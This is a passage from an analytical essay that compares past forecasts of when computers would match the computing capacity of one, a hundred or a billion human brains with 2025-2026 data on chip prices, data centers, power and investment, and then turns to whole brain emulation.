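Moravec chose $1,000 because he wanted to date the point when a brain's worth of computing would cost less than a person. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his target for computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he saw no point in spending $20 million to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". This part of the argument has held up poorly, since AI companies now spend billions of dollars on a single system, partly because one system can serve millions of customers.

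He also allowed a long gap between hardware and ability. His 2050 prediction in Scientific American assumed robots with the same 10¹⁴ instructions per second. That date is at least two decades after he expected such computers to be cheap.

### Storrs Hall's three brains

In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall applied one growth rate to three estimates of the brain's processing power. Foresight Institute's post *HEPP* reprints the passage and explains his unit, "human equivalent processing power". He rated machines by the exponent of their speed in operations per second, so the best personal computers of 2007, at about 10¹¹, rated about 11.

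His highest estimate, which he called a Kurzweil HEPP, was 10¹⁶. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections and 100 firings a second to get 10¹⁷, then lowered the exponent by one because all three numbers were maximums. A Moravec HEPP had an exponent of 13.5, the average of the two exponents Moravec had published. A Minsky HEPP was 10¹¹, because the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky kept insisting that existing computers were fast enough.

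Storrs Hall assumed that Moore's law adds 2.5 to the rating every decade at a constant price, which means processing power doubles every 14 months. At that rate, rising from 11 to 16 would take 20 years, so cheap machines would reach a Kurzweil HEPP in the late 2020s. He expected a Moravec HEPP to cost $1,000 around 2020, and a Minsky HEPP was already on sale.

If the same trend continues, $1,000 will buy 100 Kurzweil HEPPs in 2035 and a billion in 2063. With Moravec HEPPs, the dates are 2025 and 2053.

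### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil published his most explicit calculation in 2001. He used 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, as he had in 1999, and ten billion brains for the human race. The essay has four main dates:

| Capacity | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
| All human brains | 2049 | 2059 |

He got them by fitting a curve to the price and speed of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century:

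**log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11**

The logarithm rises by more each year, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would rise by the same amount. The doubling time therefore shrinks from 14 months in 2001 to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. The formula produces his dates, since the speed reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ in late 2023 and 2 × 10²⁶ in 2049.

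Kurzweil explains the shape with a small model. The speed of computers is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building them, and existing computers add to that stock in proportion to their speed. That alone gives ordinary exponential growth. He then supposes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed times spending. Growth in the growth rate follows. (His written solution contains a slip, since it makes the exponent grow only with the square of time, but the equations themselves do lead to a curve like the one he fitted.)

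Kurzweil's formula is weakest in assuming that each unit of knowledge always adds the same amount of computing speed. If improvements become harder to find, growth need not accelerate. The evidence for acceleration is also mostly old, since much of the bend in the curve comes from comparing mechanical calculators with electronic computers. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, but his formula does not depend on whether this happens.

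His dates for one brain and ten billion brains are 26 years apart. If capacity grew at a constant rate between them, it would increase tenfold every 2.6 years, and $1,000 would buy the capacity of 100 brains in 2028 and a billion in 2046. His formula gives mid-2029 and early 2047. These dates are later partly because growth in his formula starts slower and then speeds up. About half of the difference comes from rounding, because the formula reaches one brain near the end of 2023.

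Although these shifts are small, his forecast depends heavily on acceleration. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2001 value of 14 months, the formula would give one brain in 2027, 100 brains in 2035 and a billion in 2063. Acceleration brings the billion-brain date forward by 16 years. Storrs Hall's line, with almost the same doubling time and no acceleration, also reaches a billion in 2063.

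Kurzweil's other dates are similar. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he expected a $1,000 computer to match one brain by around 2020 and the average personal computer to match 1,000 by 2029. At that pace, a thousandfold gain in nine years, a personal computer would match 100 brains in 2026 and, if the pace continued after 2029, a billion in 2047.

His later forecasts are harder to compare. The 2005 forecast is for a year's worldwide output of computing, so it depends on spending as well as prices. His more recent forecasts are for intelligence, not operations per second. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him saying that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI, while the publisher of his 2024 book promises a millionfold increase. The two figures differ by about ten doublings, or a decade of progress at one doubling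 a year.

### Forecasts for the largest machine

Bostrom estimated when the world's fastest supercomputer, regardless of cost, would match the computing power of a human brain. He started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. For the brain, he used Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second as the lower bound and his own estimate of 10¹⁷ as the upper. He gave 2004 to 2008 for the lower bound and 2015 to 2024 for the upper, dates up to two years later than these assumptions produce. He added that it could take up to another decade for AI researchers to have such machines to themselves.

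Extrapolating from 1998 on Bostrom's assumptions gives the capacity of 100 brains between 2011 and 2032, and of a billion between 2034 and 2067. Bostrom would probably object to the second range, because he thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years and that anyone looking past 2012 would have to study what was physically feasible instead. The same objection applies to every forecast in this section that runs to mid-century.

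In a 2005 postscript, he noted that Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate a piece of cortex in detail, implied that simulating a whole brain in real time would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is 200 times his upper bound and would add between seven and a half and eleven and a half years at his doubling times. In a 2008 postscript, he gave less than even odds to superintelligence by 2033, although he had said in the abstract that the paper would outline the case for expecting it by about then.

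The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber also forecast the power of the largest machines. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2006), he wrote that supercomputers had roughly 1% of the raw power of a human brain and that computers got about 1,000 times faster per decade. He called the extrapolation "trivial". He cited "frequent estimates" for the 1% and gave no figure for the brain. But IBM's Blue Gene/L, the fastest computer in late 2005, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which implies about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ for the brain, close to Kurzweil's figure.

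Going from 1% of a brain to 100 brains requires a 10⁴-fold increase, which takes 13 years at his rate and gives a date of 2019. Reaching a billion brains requires a 10¹¹-fold increase, which takes 37 years and gives 2043.

Schmidhuber's own figure for 2031 was more cautious. He wrote that computers would be "at least a million times faster" by then, so supercomputers would have 10,000 "brain powers". Growing a thousandfold per decade for 25 years would make them about 32 million times faster, equivalent to 316,000 brains. If they instead grow a millionfold in 25 years, the 100-brain date moves to 2023 and the billion-brain date to 2052. The thousandfold rate, which he gave in the same sentence, puts the billion-brain date before 2050.

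His method is also inconsistent, because the thousandfold rate he reports for the 1990s and 2000s is "per Euro", a trend in price-performance, but he applies it to the largest machines.

The table puts the forecasts in comparable terms. The dates in the last two columns follow from each author's assumptions, but the authors did not publish them.

| Forecast | One brain (operations per second) | Doubling time | Capacity | 100 brains | A billion brains |
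|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 18 months | $1,000 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 12–18 months | $1,000 | 2025–2038 | 2048–2073 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴–10¹⁷ | 12–18 months | Largest machine | 2011–2032 | 2034–2067 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 14 months, shrinking to 8 | $1,000 | 2029 | 2047 |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 12 months | Largest machine | 2019 | 2043 |
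| Storrs Hall, 2007 | 10¹⁶ | 14 months | $1,000 | 2035 | 2063 |

Reaching a billion brains by 2050 therefore typically requires one of the more optimistic assumptions, either a doubling time of about a year or one that keeps shrinking.

### Saito's six litres

Motoaki Saito, a former radiologist who ran the Japanese chip company PEZY Computing, made the most literal version of the billion-brain claim. Dentsu-ho's *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015) reports that at a Tokyo conference in September 2015 he described a six-litre supercomputer with circuits equivalent to 7.3 billion human brains, roughly the world's population at the time.

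Saito measured equivalence to a brain by counting parts. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a longer report on the conference, explains that he called the capability of one person "1H" and wanted to fit the equivalent of a person's neurons and synapses into 800 cubic centimetres. The astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda, who admired the project, wrote in Univ Journal that the planned machine would have 100 billion cores to imitate the neurons and 100 trillion interconnections to imitate the synapses. Saito hoped to build it by stacking extremely thin chips and linking them by magnetic coupling instead of wires.

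Fitting 7.3 billion brains in six litres requires about a billion times the density of one brain in 0.8 litres, which is 30 doublings. Dentsu-ho also reports the growth rate Saito relied on: performance had risen a trillionfold between 1971 and 2011 and would reach 1,126 trillion times the 1971 level by 2021. Those numbers are 2⁴⁰ and 2⁵⁰, exactly one doubling a year. At that rate 30 doublings take 30 years, so even if the 1H machine were finished in 2020, the six-litre one would not follow until 2050. Yet Saito spoke of a "pre-singularity" within a decade, when science would reach its limits and medicine would free people from the problems of living.

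His nearer dates are easier to check. In 2015 he said that by 2020, with enough money, he could build an exascale computer, one that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. In *Research Ventures Working towards the Pre-Singularity and Singularity with Japanese Technology*, a set of slides in Japanese, Saito (2017) wrote that exceeding that speed in 2018 was technically possible. He also scheduled a chip called PEZY-SC4 for 2020.

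Saito already knew that such machines were hard to run. In *The Present and Future of the Immersion-Cooled Supercomputer Shoubu*, Saito (2016) reported that Shoubu, his computer at the research institute RIKEN, could not finish large calculations because its power supplies kept shutting down. It took a year to get the machine running stably with all 1,280 chips, and it passed 10¹⁵ operations per second, a thousandth of exascale, only then. He also noted in the slides that supercomputers in general were improving more slowly than before, which is hard to reconcile with the steady yearly doubling he had presented nine months earlier.

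His chips were nevertheless competitive. In late 2017 they powered Gyoukou, then the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the world at 19.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about a fiftieth of exascale speed. Three smaller machines with the same chip led the ranking for energy efficiency, according to TOP500's *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud*.

In December 2017 Tokyo prosecutors arrested Saito and a colleague, Daisuke Suzuki, on suspicion of padding expenses to obtain ¥431 million in government subsidies (The Japan Times, 2017). In July 2018 a court gave Suzuki a suspended prison sentence for a fraud of about ¥653 million and concluded that he had colluded with Saito. Saito was still on trial at the time (The Japan Times, 2018).

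The company carried on. PEZY Computing (2025) lists the PEZY-SC4s, due in 2026, which can be set beside the chip Saito had planned for 2020:

| | Plan for 2020 | Chip due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 16,192 | 2,048 |
| Speed, 64-bit numbers | 52.5 × 10¹² | 24.6 × 10¹² |
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 210 × 10¹² | 576 × 10¹² |
| Memory bandwidth | 24.4 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s |
| Chip area | 740 mm² | 556 mm² |

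The new chip came six years later than planned and has an eighth of the planned cores, although it is faster than planned at the 16-bit arithmetic used in AI. Each chip has 2,048 cores, so 100 billion cores would take 49 million chips. A core that only had to imitate one neuron could be far simpler, but by Saito's own count, none of the company's products comes close to fitting one brain into 800 cubic centimetres.

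### Which hardware arrived on time

Several of the dates have now passed, and supercomputers met the early forecasts on time. Moravec predicted 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million before 2010. He noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach his lower bound of 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and he recorded in October 2005 that Blue Gene/L had passed it. He expected them to reach his upper bound of 10¹⁷ by 2024. A hundred H100 chips supply that much at 16-bit precision, and the largest AI systems already had far more by then.

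Kurzweil's dates were slightly too early even for supercomputers. In 2001 he reported that a Blue Gene machine would reach 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2005, but by then it had reached only about a quarter of that speed. He expected a supercomputer to match one brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2010. The fastest machine of 2011, Japan's K computer, ran at half that speed.

Kurzweil's forecasts for $1,000 of computing missed by far more. He expected it to buy the capacity of one human brain in 2020 or 2023. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's prices, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second at 16 bits, or 1/220 of his estimate for one brain. His high estimate of the brain's capacity accounts for some of the gap, but his curve for computing per dollar was also too high. It has $1,000 buying 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2016, about ten years too early, and more than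 10¹⁷ by the end of 2025, about 1,200 times too much. Special hardware doesn't explain the gap either. Kurzweil assumed that chips for neural networks would be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than ordinary processors, but Epoch AI's figure is already for AI chips.

If his curve was about right for 2001, price-performance has since doubled every 21 months on average. His forecast required it to double every 14 months at first, and then at ever shorter intervals.

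Moravec's second forecast of what $1,000 would buy has held up best. He expected 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s, and at the end of 2025 $1,000 bought within about 10% of that. This comparison favors Moravec, because Epoch AI's figure covers only the chip and counts simple arithmetic on short numbers, whereas he meant a complete general-purpose computer. However, gaming cards usually offer more arithmetic per dollar than data-center chips and may have reached that level sooner.

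Storrs Hall's experience shows the risk of judging a trend too soon. In 2009, two years after his book, he was surprised to find graphics chips that performed about 2 × 10¹² operations per second and sold for roughly $500. That was about twelve times better than his trend line predicted, and Foresight Institute published his remark that a Moravec-level machine was within a hobbyist's reach. But by the end of 2025, the price of computing was about fifty times worse than the same line predicted. His $1,000 Moravec HEPP has arrived, probably within a few years of 2020. The Kurzweil HEPP he expected in the late 2020s still needs a hundredfold improvement.

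On the brain scale implied by Schmidhuber's 1%, the largest AI system probably reached 100 brains around 2020 or 2021, a year or two after the interpolated date. Colossus 2 now equals about 58,000 brains on that scale, well past the 10,000 he expected in 2031. But that figure is based on 16-bit performance, while supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers. PEZY's latest chip is 23 times slower on 64-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, and a similar slowdown would leave Colossus 2 with about 2,500 brains. Even then, 10,000 by 2031 looks easy to reach at the recent pace of growth.

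But Schmidhuber also wrote that by 2031 "even cheap devices will achieve many brain powers". At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about a third of 1% of one brain's computing power. Reaching a single brain by 2031 would take eight doublings in five or six years, more than twice the current rate. He had used the same growth rate for cheap devices and the largest systems, but the largest systems grew faster.

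## Computing capacity in 2026 and the dates it implies

On Carlsmith's central estimate, one Nvidia H100 chip has the computing capacity of one human brain, so matching a hundred brains would take a hundred chips and matching a billion would take a billion. One chip is equivalent to a hundred brains on his low estimate and a hundredth of a brain on his high estimate.

The H100 is a convenient unit because Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. On the central estimate, one H100 matches one human brain, so those counts are also numbers of brains. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100 (*AI Chip Users Documentation*), but the dates below use the 16-bit speed.

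### Why AI chips look faster than supercomputers

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by a different measure, the speed at which each machine solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. A 32-bit number holds about seven, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), and the 8-bit and 16-bit formats common in AI hold fewer.

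Scientists need the extra digits because a weather simulation feeds the result of each step into the next, and small rounding errors can grow over many thousands of steps. Rounding errors matter less in a neural network because each unit adds up many products and the errors partly cancel. Multiplier circuits for short numbers are much smaller, so designers can fit many more of them on a chip. That is how PEZY's newest chip can be 23 times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones.

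Low-precision arithmetic seems fair for comparisons with the brain, because neurons are noisy and probably don't compute to 16 digits. But forecasters such as Bostrom started from supercomputer speeds for 64-bit arithmetic. Checking their dates against the specification sheets of AI chips therefore counts in their favor a speed gain of ten times or more that came from lowering the precision. TOP500 scores are also measured on a real calculation, whereas counts of H100-equivalents add up theoretical peak speeds.

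### What $1,000 buys

Price-performance grows slowest of the three quantities that forecasters have called capacity. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar spent on AI chips in early 2023 bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second, two-fifths of what it bought at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years corresponds to growth of 49% a year, but price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

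One change of generation is weak evidence for a trend that has to last half a century, but a longer comparison supports it. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher. That gain over nine years also amounts to a doubling every 1.7 years. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement at only about 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years.

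Chips also differ widely from the average. Google's TPU v6e provides 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, 2.6 times the average for late 2025, partly because Google pays what its manufacturing partners charge, while companies that buy from Nvidia also pay Nvidia's large profit margin.

### The largest data center

In August 2024 the largest AI data center had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest is now Colossus 2, with 1,475,000, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1,019,000. China is far behind. The same source lists Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which is still about 100,000 brain-equivalents on the central estimate.

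The record has doubled every seven months, but building plans suggest that growth will slow. Two more doublings at that pace would bring the record to 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months. Another company could still open a larger site. But a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI looks for construction in satellite images, so a rival site due to open in January 2028 would probably be visible by now.

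Earlier growth came about equally from more chips and faster ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the number of chips in the leading systems and the speed per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and by 2024 xAI's Colossus had 200,000.

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres. The buildings don't have to be connected by a network, so a data center isn't necessarily one computer.

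### All the AI chips in the world

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were in use if a chip takes three months to install, and about 12 million if it takes six.

Sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only mean that buyers were waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will come to about 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the world's total to about 53 million by the end of the year.

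This capacity has many users. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest ran other companies' models and services, such as the systems that choose advertisements.

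### The recalculated dates

Here is the calculation for $1,000 of chips and the central brain estimate. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives 8.75 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A hundred brains need 10¹⁷, or 1,143 times as much:

**end of 2025 + 1.7 × log₂(1,143) = end of 2025 + 1.7 × 10.2 = 2043**

A billion brains need 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is 11.4 billion times as much as $1,000 bought:

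**end of 2025 + 1.7 × log₂(1.14 × 10¹⁰) = end of 2025 + 1.7 × 33.4 = 2083**

Dividing by 16 assumes that a chip's speed halves whenever the numbers it processes double in length. That isn't exactly true of every chip, but the error is probably less than a factor of two.

The other rows of the table use the same formula. For the largest site, the calculation starts from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 and doubles them every seven months. For the world, it starts from 20 million at the end of 2025 and doubles them every nine months, because the total can't keep growing faster than sales.

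| Meaning of capacity | Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | 100 brains | A billion brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 of chips | Low (10¹³) | 2032 | 2072 |
| $1,000 of chips | Central (10¹⁵) | 2043 | 2083 |
| $1,000 of chips | High (10¹⁷) | 2055 | 2094 |
| Largest site | Low | before 2019 | 2028 |
| Largest site | Central | before 2019 | 2032 |
| Largest site | High | about 2022 | 2036 |
| All AI chips | Low | before 2022 | 2025 |
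| All AI chips | Central | before 2022 | 2030 |
| All AI chips | High | before 2022 | 2035 |

None of the measures in the table puts both milestones between now and 2050. Chips costing $1,000 may well match 100 brains before 2050, but they would not match a billion until decades after 2050. To reach a billion by 2050, price-performance would have to double every 8.6 months, more than twice as fast as it does. The largest site and the world as a whole have already passed 100 brains, and the trends put both at a billion well before 2050.

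### Which input matters most

The date when computing capacity reaches a billion human brains depends most on which chips are counted. On the central estimate, all the world's chips together reach it in 2030, while $1,000 worth of chips reaches it in 2083, 53 years later.

The high brain estimate is 10,000 times the low one. Using the high estimate instead of the low one makes the date for $1,000 of chips 23 years later and the date for the largest site eight years later. For $1,000 of chips, uncertainty about the doubling time matters slightly more than the brain estimate. Epoch AI's interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years for the doubling time gives dates from 2073 to 2103, and growth of 30% a year gives 2114.

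The date for the world total depends little on which recent growth rate is used. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would give 2029. For Nvidia's chips alone, Epoch AI found growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which would give late 2030. If the true total is 50% higher or lower than 20 million, the date moves by nine months at most, but an end to the growth trend could move it by many years.

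The table also shows that the growth trends for the largest site and for the world can't both continue until about 2040. The largest site holds about 3% of the world's AI capacity today, and its capacity doubles every seven months while the world's doubles every nine. At those rates, the site would hold about 15% of the world total in 2032, 40% in 2036, and more than 100% by about 2040, which is impossible.

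A different weakness of the $1,000 dates is that nobody needs to buy the capacity of a billion brains for $1,000. That capacity required $11 trillion worth of chips in late 2025. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will cost about $650 million at the start of 2050. If price-performance improves by 30% a year instead, it will cost about $21 billion. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* estimates that the most expensive system of June 2025, xAI's Colossus, already used more than $7 billion of hardware, so a large company could probably afford the chips by 2050.

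### Electricity

A billion H100s would draw 700 gigawatts at 700 watts each. Cooling, networking and the rest of each server also use power. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for them, which would bring the total to 1,750 gigawatts, about half of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity the world generates on average.

A billion living brains use about 20 gigawatts, and the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks can draw up to 20.4 gigawatts. If all 99 were as efficient as Colossus 2, they would hold about 19 million brain-equivalents on the central estimate, so AI hardware would need more than fifty times as much power as the brains it matched. But on the low estimate, Colossus 2 uses only about 8 watts per brain-equivalent, less than half of what a living brain uses.

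Newer chips need less power for the same work. Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 845 watts per H100-equivalent with the servers included. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. Over the previous two years, OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold while its electrical capacity grew about 9.5-fold, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third each year.

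Epoch AI's figures give a similar pace. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing every seven, which implies that efficiency doubles about every two years. Chip specifications give a slower estimate. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists Nvidia's H200, which has the same rated speed as the H100, at 15,800 units of processing performance and 700 watts, and the newer B300 at 60,000 units and 1,400 watts. The B300 therefore has 1.9 times the performance per watt, and it came almost three years after the first H100s. Some of that gain comes from a 4-bit number format that the older chips lack.

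Even with these gains, the 2030 date for the whole world looks too early, because it requires 50 times the capacity of late 2025. If efficiency improves by a third each year, that takes about 15 times as much power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that in January 2026 the world's AI data centers could already draw about as much power as New York State does at its peak. Utilities would have to connect an additional load about fourteen times that size in four years.

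The 2032 date for a single site is even less believable. If the record for power use at one site kept doubling every ten months, a site with a billion brain-equivalents would draw about 118 gigawatts. That is more than ten times New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts, and more than any grid could deliver to one place.

If instead no site ever gets more than 10 gigawatts for its computing equipment, a billion brain-equivalents would have to run on 10 watts each, about 85 times less than at Colossus 2. That requires 6.4 doublings of efficiency. At two to three years per doubling, a single site would reach that efficiency between about 2040 and 2046. These dates are close to those futurists have given, but this is partly coincidence because the 10-gigawatt limit is arbitrary. With the high estimate for the brain, the same site would need another 13 to 20 years.

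The necessary gain is physically possible. From Carlsmith's figures, 20 watts could in principle support about 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations per second with multiplier circuits like those in use today. An H100 performs about 6 × 10¹³ per 20 watts, so efficiency could double roughly 17 times. Engineers will probably run into trouble much earlier, because transistors become unreliable when they switch at very low voltages and moving data around a chip also uses energy. The single-site date depends on whether they can achieve 6.4 of those doublings, which is an open question.

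### Making the chips and paying for them

Chip factories have kept up with demand surprisingly well. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful model. Epoch AI found that the tightest limits in 2025 were on memory and on advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, rather than on the processors themselves. Companies can build more packaging and memory plants, but this takes time and money.

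Epoch AI estimates that chips typically wear out or become uneconomic after three to six years. Keeping a billion H100-equivalents in service would therefore mean replacing about 170 to 330 million a year. At the end of 2025, companies were buying about 21 million a year.

Money is the more serious constraint. Computing capacity can grow 2.5-fold a year only if spending rises by nearly 70% a year on top of the gains in price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Three more years of 70% growth would bring it to about $5 trillion in 2029, and nine years would bring it to more than $100 trillion, about as much as current world output. The 2030 date on the central estimate is therefore financially extreme but conceivable, while the 2035 date on the high estimate would need an economy transformed by AI.

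The big AI developers have so far avoided this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. But if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept quadrupling while the total tripled every year, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, as Epoch AI points out, growing fourfold a year would require investment to more than double annually, even allowing for cheaper chips.

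Outside investors are becoming more important. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings. AI shares fell late in 2026, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Selling shares now raises less money, and lenders may become more cautious.

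A two-month fall doesn't show that construction will stop. An Epoch AI analysis of Anthropic's plans concluded in August, before the fall, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Spending that depends on a few fast-growing customers could shrink quickly if their revenue fell short of expectations.

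A harsher test is to assume that spending on AI chips never grows again. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's price data. If spending stayed at that quarterly rate, adjusted for inflation, and each chip lasted five years, the world's computing capacity would still grow, because each year's money would buy better chips than the last.

| Growth in price-performance | A billion brains, central estimate | A billion brains, high estimate |
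|---|---|---|
| 49% a year | 2034 | 2045 |
| 30% a year | 2037 | 2054 |

If spending did not grow, the world would reach a billion brain-equivalents only four to seven years later than on the current trend. The power needed would also be more manageable. With efficiency doubling every two and a half to three years, the computing equipment would draw very roughly 100 gigawatts in 2037, about six times what the equipment in the 99 sites draws at full capacity.

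This makes the worldwide milestone a much safer forecast than the single-site one. On the central estimate, the world would reach it before 2050 unless spending collapsed or chips stopped getting cheaper. If price-performance stopped improving at the end of 2025, spending $240 billion a year would never keep more than about 100 million brain-equivalents in service.

### What could bring the dates forward

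Cheaper chips could bring the $1,000 dates forward. If every buyer could get Google's price for a TPU v6e, price-performance would rise by a factor of 2.6, and the dates would come a little over two years sooner. This gain could happen only once, because profit margins can't keep falling.

Better use of the same chips could matter more. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as peak speed. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while its 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Chip designers are evidently working on the bandwidth shortage that makes chips compare so badly with brains. These improvements make each brain-equivalent more useful but don't change the number of brain-equivalents.

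AI could also speed up its own supply of hardware, either by helping to design chips or by making the economy grow faster. Epoch AI thinks investment could keep doubling every year if economic growth sped up. In that case, even the high-estimate date of 2035 would no longer look absurd. But using that growth as evidence for the date would be circular, because the growth would require AI that is already good enough to transform the economy.

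Progress is fastest in lowering the price of a given result. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the prices of AI models that reached the same scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Better value in chips accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and better software, stronger competition and other causes account for the remaining factor of three to seven. A billion brain-equivalents in 2035 could therefore do far more than a billion would have done in 2025, and a forecast that counts only chips would leave out this gain.

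## Building a working model of the brain

Chips with the capacity of a billion brains would still need software, and the most literal approach is to copy a brain. A neural model is a computer model of neurons and their connections, meant to reproduce what brain tissue does. A whole brain emulation is a neural model of an entire brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue in *Whole Brain Emulation* that to build a mind, people mainly need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The builders could have both without understanding the mind or knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. This appeals to forecasters because it turns an open-ended scientific problem into a long list of measurements.

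Brain emulation assumes that a model can leave out details below some level, just as a program can imitate an old game console without simulating the electric currents inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model an "emulation" only if it behaves like the original brain for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

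### From living tissue to a running program

Researchers record brain activity in living animals. They insert electrodes, or they give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when a cell is active and film the glow through a microscope. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. No recording captures every spike in a whole brain. The glowing proteins respond slowly, sessions last only minutes or hours, and researchers usually have to hold the animal's head still. The recordings also miss most of the brain's chemical signals.

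The amount of data that such recordings capture per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports growth from about 1,000 measurements a second in the 1980s to 20 million today (a million cells sampled 20 times a second), which is a doubling every 2.8 years. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second in a mouse and 17 trillion in a person. If the trend continued, researchers could record a whole mouse brain around 2050 and a whole human brain between 2075 and 2080. Physical limits may well stop it earlier, because microscopes can't image deep into the brain and electrodes damage it.

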